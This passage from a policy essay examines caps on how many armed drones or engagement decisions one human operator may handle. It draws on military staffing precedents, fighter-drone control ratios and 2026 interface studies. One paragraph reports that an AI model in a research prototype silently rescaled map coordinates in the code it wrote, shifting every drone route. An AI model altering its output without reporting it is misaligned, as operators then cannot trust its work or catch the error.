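One answer comes from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which counts the submunitions inside a cluster bomb even though the pilot releases only one weapon. A vehicle cap could likewise count every aircraft able to attack a separate target, as the draft wording above does. This works for 60 identical drones but less well for Sari's network, where a camera drone finds the van, software on a distant server identifies it and artillery fires the shell.

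A decision cap avoids most of the problem because it counts the proposals that reach a person, whatever hardware they come from. However, the rule must specify who that person is. If one officer approves the identification and another releases the weapon, each could claim that the other did the real review. The rule should apply the cap to everyone whose approval the attack requires.

The report's description applies to weapons capable of finding and attacking a target without intervention by the person operating them. In the United Nations transcript, the chair stressed that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a swarm that could attack by itself would still be covered when its operator has set it to require approval. A swarm that physically can't fire without approval would seem not to be covered, even if the operator approves everything at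 a glance. A future treaty that used the report's description to define its scope might therefore exclude such a swarm, even though it needs a workload limit as much as any other.

### One number for every mission

Military planners can fairly object that a limit suited to a crowded port makes no sense at sea, where confirming that a target is a warship may take five seconds and there may be no civilians in sight. Several states also want to make this kind of judgement themselves. Russia told the September meeting that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control, and Türkiye put on record that human control shouldn't mean constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

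A decision cap is compatible with Türkiye's position because it applies only when a drone proposes an attack, and leaves the flying and searching to the drones. The variety of missions is a harder problem. The best answer is probably a rule that specifies the test method and sets the limit for each type of mission from the test results, with a low default for untested missions. An army that had tested its operators against warships could then use a higher limit at sea, but would fall back to five or fewer near a town.

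The civil waivers show how this could go wrong. Companies obtained very different ratios, and the public can't always tell what evidence supported them. Armed forces would have even more freedom to define a mission generously and keep the test results secret.

### Checking a secret interface

Few armies would let foreigners watch their operators at work, because an enemy could learn from the control station what the drones can see, how the software ranks targets and how quickly the swarm reacts. The draft from the UN's GGE on LAWS reflects this reluctance. It encouraged only a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye stated that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data.

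Some checks don't require access to the interface. A government could have a body outside the service that bought the swarm run the operator test, and report the results to a parliamentary committee with security clearance. It could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's decision log with a neutral party. Nobody could read the log's contents from the fingerprint, but investigators looking into an attack on civilians could use it to check whether anyone had later altered the log.

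Logs and tests would not let one country confirm during a war that its rival was obeying the limit, because logs can be false from the start and the tested software can differ from the version used at the front. A workload limit would therefore work poorly as an arms-control measure that relies on mutual inspection. Armies could still apply it through their own training, orders and courts, as they do with much of the law of war. This is less reassuring than inspection, but states already handle the duty to verify targets this way, without foreign inspectors checking in real time.

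### A cap that removes the operator

A limit on how much operators may review could give armies a reason to remove them. If five reviews in five minutes is too slow, a commander can buy drones that attack without approval, and the cap won't apply. The rule would then have made matters worse, because even a hurried operator will sometimes notice that a target is civilian, such as a school bus.

The draft wording for the decision cap closes this gap by requiring approval for every attack. But a state that accepted a cap on its operators might still reject that requirement. Russia sees no convincing case for more restrictions on autonomous weapons, and says the weapons could reduce the harm war causes. The United States also wants more freedom to develop them, according to ABC News.

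A weaker clause, which might be easier to agree on, would allow attacks without approval, but no more than the available operators could have reviewed. At the port, a swarm with one operator could make at most five attacks in five minutes, with or without approval. Removing the operator's approval would still save the army some effort, but it would not make the swarm faster. The clause resembles the limit on autonomous engagements in the December draft, but adds a time period and a number of people.

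The ICRC argues that the existing legal duty to take precautions may require an army to choose a weapon that lets a person step in before the strike, if using it is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. This would make it harder for an army whose swarm already has working approval controls to justify switching them off. However, feasibility depends partly on military considerations. A commander with one operator and 20 targets could say there was no time to ask for approval, even though the army caused that problem by assigning only one operator.

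## Military pressure for fewer operators

An army can weaken a workload limit without cutting operators by giving each of them more to do. None of the main texts limits how much work a swarm operator can be given, so there is no record of militaries keeping or breaking such a limit under pressure. The closest precedents are staffing standards that the US Air Force and Navy set for themselves but failed to meet for years while demand for their drones and ships stayed high.

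### Ten pilots for one patrol

The Air Force plans its Predator and Reaper crews around the combat air patrol, which keeps one armed drone in the air almost continuously. It had set a standard of ten pilots per patrol. Pentagon officials thought that was too many, so in 2008 the Air Force commissioned a study. The study recommended nine, but the Air Force kept ten. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these crews in 2014, Air Force officials said ten was probably too few because the study had left out work such as launching and landing the drones.

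In practice, units had between 7 and 8.5 pilots per patrol, and at times only six. Someone has to be at the controls 168 hours a week. Ten pilots would each fly about 17 of those hours, on top of briefings, training and paperwork. Seven pilots would each fly 24 hours, and six would each fly 28.

The Air Force warned in its own instructions that too few crews would reduce combat capability and flight safety, and it tried to refuse some requests for patrols on those grounds. But the Joint Staff, which settles disputes between field commanders and the services that supply their forces, overrode some of the refusals. The Air Force also had no minimum crew level below which a unit had to stop taking on patrols.

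GAO recommended that the Air Force set a minimum number of pilots per patrol. According to the follow-up notes in GAO's *Air Force*, the Air Force set the minimum at ten on 30 November 2015, nearly 20 months after the audit, and wrote it into a formal standard in 2017. It also reduced the number of patrols crews had to fly.

The shortage of people lasted longer. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) reports that patrols had grown from 33 in 2008 to 60 in 2015, and quotes a general who told the Senate of "an insatiable demand". Between August 2015 and September 2019, the number of pilots rose from 908 to 1,320, while funded posts rose from 1,168 to 1,652. The share of funded posts without a pilot fell only slightly, from 22 per cent to 20, partly because the Air Force was adding posts so that crews could spend time away from combat. It approved that policy in January 2017 but didn't expect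 to carry it out fully until 2024.

Training suffered too. The Air Force had pulled instructors out of its drone school to fly patrols, and at one point it had so few that it shortened the course. The Army had a similar problem. GAO found that from late 2012 to early 2015 the Army waived the entry requirements for about 40 per cent of the drone pilots training as instructors.

### More hours, same number of aircraft

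Ten pilots per patrol is a measure of total staffing, not of how many aircraft each pilot flies at once. The pilots work in shifts, and whether a patrol has ten of them or six, the one on duty normally flies a single aircraft with the help of a sensor operator. These crews could have obeyed a cap on vehicles per operator, or on decisions in five minutes, and still worked far too many hours.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strike Predators Now Fly in Fours* describes an Air Force test in which one pilot flew four Predators, attacking with one while the other three circled. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator, so the four needed five people instead of the usual eight, a smaller saving than the number of aircraft per pilot suggests.

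General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, told the defence publisher Janes that an earlier system for controlling several aircraft was never adopted. Its newer system is meant for transit flights and routine surveillance. In a December 2023 demonstration, an ordinary crew of two controlled three Reapers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but they only took over the aircraft, moved their orbits, and made them climb and descend.

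When the Air Force ran short of pilots, it mostly lengthened their hours and trimmed their training, and did not routinely give them more aircraft. Better automation makes giving each pilot more aircraft more attractive now than it was then, but a rule based only on the number of drones per pilot would not have covered the longer hours and reduced training.

### Destroyers with smaller crews

Between 2003 and 2012 the Navy cut the crews of its ships under a policy called optimal manning, expecting automation to take over much of the work. According to Federal News Network, the expected productivity gains did not occur. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that higher maintenance costs cancelled out the savings on pay, and GAO later said the cuts had lacked analytical support.

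The Navy's standard allowed sailors 81 hours on duty a week, including 70 hours of productive work. A Navy review found that they were on duty for 108 hours and working for 90. By 2015 the Navy had restored some of the posts, but it still planned crews using the 70-hour standard rather than the hours sailors worked.

GAO warned in May 2017 that smaller crews might be leading to overwork. A month later the destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship, and in August the John S. McCain collided with another. The two accidents killed 17 sailors. According to GAO's summary, the Navy's investigations found that overwork, fatigue and poor training contributed.

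The crew cuts were not solely to blame for the collisions. Navy Times (2021) reports that the Fitzgerald had gone without essential quartermasters, the sailors who help to navigate, and that the McCain had borrowed sailors from other ships who had no training on its steering system. The 108-hour figure is also weak evidence of how tired the people on watch were on those two nights. But a fleet with more trained sailors would have had less need to borrow them.

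After the collisions, Senator John McCain called for an immediate end to 100-hour work weeks, Reuters reported. By 2023 the average surface ship had 14 more sailors than in the summer of 2017, according to a Navy statement in Military Times (2023).

The Navy's way of counting crews made some of the remaining shortage hard to see. The Washington Times (2021) describes GAO's complaint that the Navy compared its crews with the posts it had money for, rather than the posts the ships needed. Suppose a ship needs 300 sailors, has funding for 270 and sails with 260. It has 96 per cent of the crew it has funding for, but 87 per cent of the crew it needs.

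Even a clear limit can have little effect in practice. The surface fleet's standard calls for sailors to have at least 7.5 hours a day available for sleep. HSToday reports Navy figures showing that they had 6.26 hours available on average and slept for 5.25.

### Drone wingmen and a ratio that keeps rising

An Air Force programme would give each pilot more aircraft to control. Its drone wingmen, officially called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside fighters and take orders from their pilots. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that two designs are in production and that the Air Force wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. Pilots of the F-22, a single-seat fighter, are due to control them first. Unlike the operator at the river port, these pilots must also fly their own aircraft.

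The planned ratio of drones to fighters has risen since 2023. In March of that year Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, announced a plan for 1,000 drones, which assumed two for each of 500 fighters. Janes' *Aiming high* quotes Kendall calling the planning figure "somewhat arbitrary" and saying the final ratio would depend on what the technology could support. In September 2024, Janes reported, Kendall spoke of an initial range of three to five drones per fighter and said the service was now discussing bigger numbers. Proposals have since ranged from three to eight drones per fighter (3:1 to 8:1 in the Air Force's notation). Trevithick found it unclear how many drones the service currently expects one person to manage.

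The increase may be justified. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* quotes a general named Kunkel as saying that the Air Force had reduced pilots' workload enough for them to use the drones very effectively. The magazine reports that the Air Force's director of force design believed this was possible with less sophisticated autonomy than the service had expected to need. These officials want the programme to succeed, so their judgements carry less weight than a measured trial.

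Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, was much less comfortable. On 1 December 2026 he said that the mental load was already overwhelming operators. He warned that once the drones and their sensors were all connected, "we risk drowning people in the data". Kunkel and Cropsey could both be right, because a pilot may find it easy to tell eight drones where to go but be unable to absorb what they send back.

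General Cropsey wanted software that turns a complicated battle into a few simple, intuitive decisions, and wanted pilots to make those decisions faster, but did not propose a maximum number of drones. Cropsey also warned against reckless speed and favoured making mistakes in simulators first. This is sensible engineering, but a simple display can hide why a decision is hard. If software marks a white van with a red symbol, the operator's workload goes down even if the symbol is wrong.

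The programme's deadlines leave limited room for caution. Slides from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) include "Schedule is sacred" among the lessons learned. They also appear to list restrictive guidance as a cultural obstacle, but don't specify which guidance.

### One operator and a mixed fleet

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is software that would let one person direct different kinds of uncrewed vehicles as a team. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, announced a $100 million prize for it in a January news release (DIU, 2026).

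The software should accept orders by voice, text or touch and turn them into instructions for the machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to describe the effect they sought, along with its timing, priorities and constraints, in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why, and that the military wanted to act faster.

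Those two wishes can conflict. An operator at the port needs only a few seconds to say "keep every white van away from the north gate", but then has to check whether the software is treating this as an order to watch the vans, block the road or attack. Plain language makes an order quicker to give but may make it slower to check, because the same sentence can mean several things. Interaction time includes both steps, so a trial that timed only the order would greatly overestimate fan-out.

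On 19 November 2026 the department announced progress on software to let one operator command a mixed drone fleet. The evaluation looked at whether operators could task, manage and understand vehicles of many kinds, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Max Strasiser, a senior Navy SEAL who helps run the effort, said the software would "cut operator workload".

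But neither announcement states how many vehicles one operator controlled, how workload was measured or how often operators noticed a mistake. The department says it will publish the results when the contest ends. Until then, no public workload test supports the claim, though the developers may have run one in private. Requiring operators to understand the system is a good start, but "understand" could mean anything from correctly answering questions about the situation when a simulation is paused to telling an interviewer that the display was clear.

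### Why commanders want more drones per person

Demand for such software starts with the number of drones the Pentagon is buying. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026) records a hearing on 5 March at which the chairman, Roger Wicker, said he expected the Pentagon to receive 300,000 small drones by 2027. Congress had set aside $2.5 billion for small drones in a 2025 law, and the Drone Dominance programme had committed $1.1 billion over 18 months. The programme's first order was for 30,000 one-way attack drones at $5,000 each. Its manager, Travis Metz, wanted the price below $2,000 by the end of the programme.

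A stock of 300,000 drones would not all fly at once, and Metz expected troops to use up most of the early deliveries in training. If 1 per cent were in the air together, those 3,000 drones would need 3,000 operators at one each, or 250 at a ratio of 1:12. As drones get cheaper, the operator also accounts for a larger share of the cost of using one, so the incentive to raise the ratio would grow even if the number of drones stayed the same.

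The Pentagon is trying to train more people as well. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, with new military job specialties for people who work with autonomous systems (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress passes the necessary laws, the command should exist by 1 October 2027. An interim team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for it.

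Proper careers for drone operators could ease the kind of shortage that wore down Reaper crews. Hegseth also wants the command to both buy and operate drones. This should help engineers learn quickly from operators, but it would also put buyers close to the people who judge whether operators can cope, which strengthens the case for an outside tester.

Jamming creates a different kind of pressure, because an operator can't supervise a drone whose radio link has failed. Metz wanted drones in the second round of the drone competition, planned for August 2026, to face jamming of both satellite navigation and communications. Companies would also have to reduce pilots' mental load so that pilots didn't have to fly the drone constantly.

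Competitors in the first round had already tried different ways to deal with jamming. Some drones trailed a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam by radio. Others used automated target recognition for the last 100 metres. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers that distance in five seconds, so a person could do little in that time even with a perfect link. Who picked the target matters because an operator who chose it has still made the engagement decision if the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, whereas no person has made that decision if the software picks a target after the link fails.

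The war in Ukraine adds to the urgency. Senator Jeanne Shaheen told the hearing that Ukrainian companies revised their drones every two weeks, while the Pentagon held its competitions every six months. Answering a similar concern, Metz said the software could change much faster than the aircraft, with some models retrained weekly or even nightly. At that pace, an operator test that takes a month to organise would be out of date before it finished, unless the rules specify which changes are large enough to require a new test.

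Witnesses also pointed to drone efforts abroad. Owen West, the programme's senior adviser, said that adversaries were making cheap drones by the million while bureaucracy was slowing the United States. He repeated Hegseth's view that the main risk was "risk aversion". Major General Steven Marks, who by then led the autonomous warfare group, cited Rubicon, a Russian drone unit created to hunt valuable targets quickly. Metz put Ukraine's production at about 4.5 million drones in 2025.

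These are strong arguments for having more drones but weaker ones for having fewer operators. A country can fly an enormous number of drones with one pilot each if it trains enough pilots, and nobody at the hearing said how many drones a Russian, Chinese or Ukrainian operator supervises.

Senators asked about human control. When Jack Reed raised the danger of miscalculation, Metz answered that operators were "on the loop" all the time, which normally means that they supervise and can intervene. Mark Kelly pointed out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't necessarily require a person to be involved when a weapon selects or attacks a target. When asked whether a human had to make the final decision, Marks said that every system must comply with the law of armed conflict, which left the question open. The witnesses discussed workload as something that better technology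 should reduce, and nobody proposed a maximum workload for an operator.

### A brigade that wanted fewer drones

Commanders don't always want more drones. *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says* (Seck, 2025) describes the division's tests of small drones, including on exercises in the Philippines. Colonel Dave Lamborn, who commanded one of its brigades, said only so many devices were useful. The smallest units already had to shoot, move and look after their weapons, and drones could overload them. Lamborn wanted to keep drones at platoon level, about three dozen soldiers, and above.

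No law or treaty required the brigade to do this. Overloaded soldiers fight badly, so a good commander has a reason to protect them, just as the Air Force had a reason to refuse some of the patrols. But Lamborn's limit was about who should carry drones, and was partly due to the difficulty of charging batteries in the jungle, so it isn't evidence of how many drones a trained operator can supervise.

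Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division, who was on the same panel, saw the limit as temporary. He said that a typical brigade in the division had 300 to 400 drones, and that commanders had to choose between carrying batteries and ammunition. He wanted technology to improve until a unit could handle an "unlimited" number of drones.

An army acting in its own interest is also more likely to catch some errors than others. Commanders soon notice when overloaded operators crash drones or miss enemy vehicles. They find it much harder to notice when operators start approving the wrong targets, particularly if nobody visits the site of the attack. In Dunlap's tests with armed drones, wrong approvals were the error that increased with more automation. An army could therefore settle on a workload that meets its own idea of success but is well above the level at which operators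 can judge targets properly.

### Whether better interfaces raise the ceiling

If technology can keep operators from becoming overloaded, a rising ratio need not be a problem. Two studies from 2026 offer a partial test.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality display that shows a miniature city with the drones flying around it. The operator can follow the whole fleet, change a drone's route or take one over by hand. Six experienced pilots used it to inspect simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varied order, for seven minutes each time. The researchers paused each session three times to ask the pilots questions.

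| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots could supervise five to ten drones while keeping their situation awareness. The table supports five better than ten, because most of the decline in pilots' awareness of the drones' safety came between five and ten drones. Output per drone hardly changed over that range, so a manager who looked only at the number of points covered would have seen almost no drawback to doubling the fleet.

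The drop in output per drone at 15 drones is hard to interpret. The largest fleet covered about nine-tenths of the buildings' 532 inspection points, so some drones may have had less left to do. With only six pilots, individual differences could also account for much of the pattern.

With five drones, some pilots improved the routes. With 15, the pilots mostly left the drones alone and responded to alarms. One said that five would be comfortable in the real world and that ten would be "pushing it". All six used the same display, so the study can't show whether FleetScape raised the limit compared with an ordinary screen, but it does show that a modern interface hasn't removed the limit for this kind of work.

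The other study, *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the plain-language commands that the Pentagon wants. An operator can send out up to five simulated drones with a single sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire. An AI model picks places on a map to inspect, ordinary software divides them among the drones, and a smaller model looks for the fire in the pictures. The system found the incident in 244 of 255 missions.

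The operator's order was a sentence of the same length however many drones flew, so giving it took no extra effort. Checking the results could take much more. A mission typically returned 37 pictures, and between 5 and 43 per cent of them didn't show the incident, depending on its type. At five seconds a picture, checking them would take the operator about three minutes, longer than the 142 seconds of flying time saved by using five drones instead of one. The researchers suggest grouping pictures of the same place, which would help.

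Sautenkov and colleagues tested no human operators, so their study can't show whether people would catch the system's mistakes. In five of the 11 failed missions, the model sent no drone near the incident, which an operator might have noticed by looking at the planned routes. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the software didn't report it, so an operator who saw only the reported pictures couldn't have caught the mistake.

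A more worrying error occurred in an earlier prototype, in which AI models wrote the code that assigned the routes. One model changed the scale of the map coordinates without reporting the change, which shifted every route. The team fixed this by having ordinary software assign the routes. A similar error in an armed swarm could move every drone away from the area its operator intended, even though the operator's instruction would still look correct.

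The study also found a limit that has nothing to do with workload. Flight time in seconds followed

$$T(N) = 332 + \frac{174}{N}$$

where N is the number of drones. The 332 seconds are mostly the trip to the area and back, which extra drones can't shorten. Of the 174 seconds that they can save, the second drone saves 87 and the fifth saves fewer than nine. A commander who saw this forecast might decide that two drones were enough. It applies to one kind of search, though, and a commander who expects to lose half the drones to enemy fire has a good reason to send more.

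### Which limits would bend first

The live pause for overloaded operators is the limit most likely to fail in combat, because a commander under fire would want to override it. The Joint Staff overrode the Air Force's worries about tired crews in much less urgent conditions. Each override would in effect waive the limit, and after enough of them everyone would treat the pause as a warning they could ignore.

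In peacetime, a cap on vehicles would probably be loosened sooner. Planners have already gone from two drones per fighter to larger numbers, before the drones have entered service. Better automation does let people supervise more drones, so some increases will be justified, which makes it hard to spot the ones made for convenience. An army that couldn't get the cap raised could change how it counts and treat a swarm as one vehicle, much as the Navy made its crews look fuller by comparing them with its budget.

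An operator test would be weakened more gradually and less visibly. At Fort Benning, experienced military operators got two hours of training on each drone system before they tried it on missions. That may be enough to judge whether a simple attack drone is easy to use, and letting the eventual users do the scoring was a good decision. But it is far too little to find out how someone supervises a swarm late in a long shift. With new software every week and a fixed delivery date, it would be easiest to accept an old result or waive the next test, as the Army waived the requirements for its instructors.

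A cap on engagement decisions looks more durable, since better flight automation gives nobody a reason to raise it. But the cap works only if a person must approve attacks; otherwise an army could avoid it by letting software decide. That requirement is vulnerable because a drone that must wait for approval may never attack under heavy jamming, and its commander will see the requirement as the problem.

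Dropping the requirement for operator approval would be the most serious way for a limit to fail, but it isn't inevitable. An operator can approve an attack on a particular radar station before the drone loses contact, and a cable can keep the link open on shorter flights. Neither method lets an operator approve an attack on a van that the drone finds after losing contact. Under a rule that requires approval for every attack, that drone would have to return or crash without firing. The army would lose a chance to attack each time, so commanders would press hardest to change this part of the rule.

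The staffing precedents also suggest that erosion is easier to reverse when there are records of it. Because the Air Force kept count, GAO could show that patrols had seven pilots instead of ten, and the service then adopted a minimum. A decision log could serve the same purpose for an armed swarm. If the army doesn't keep one, or shows it only to the people who want more drones, an auditor will have nothing to compare with the limit.
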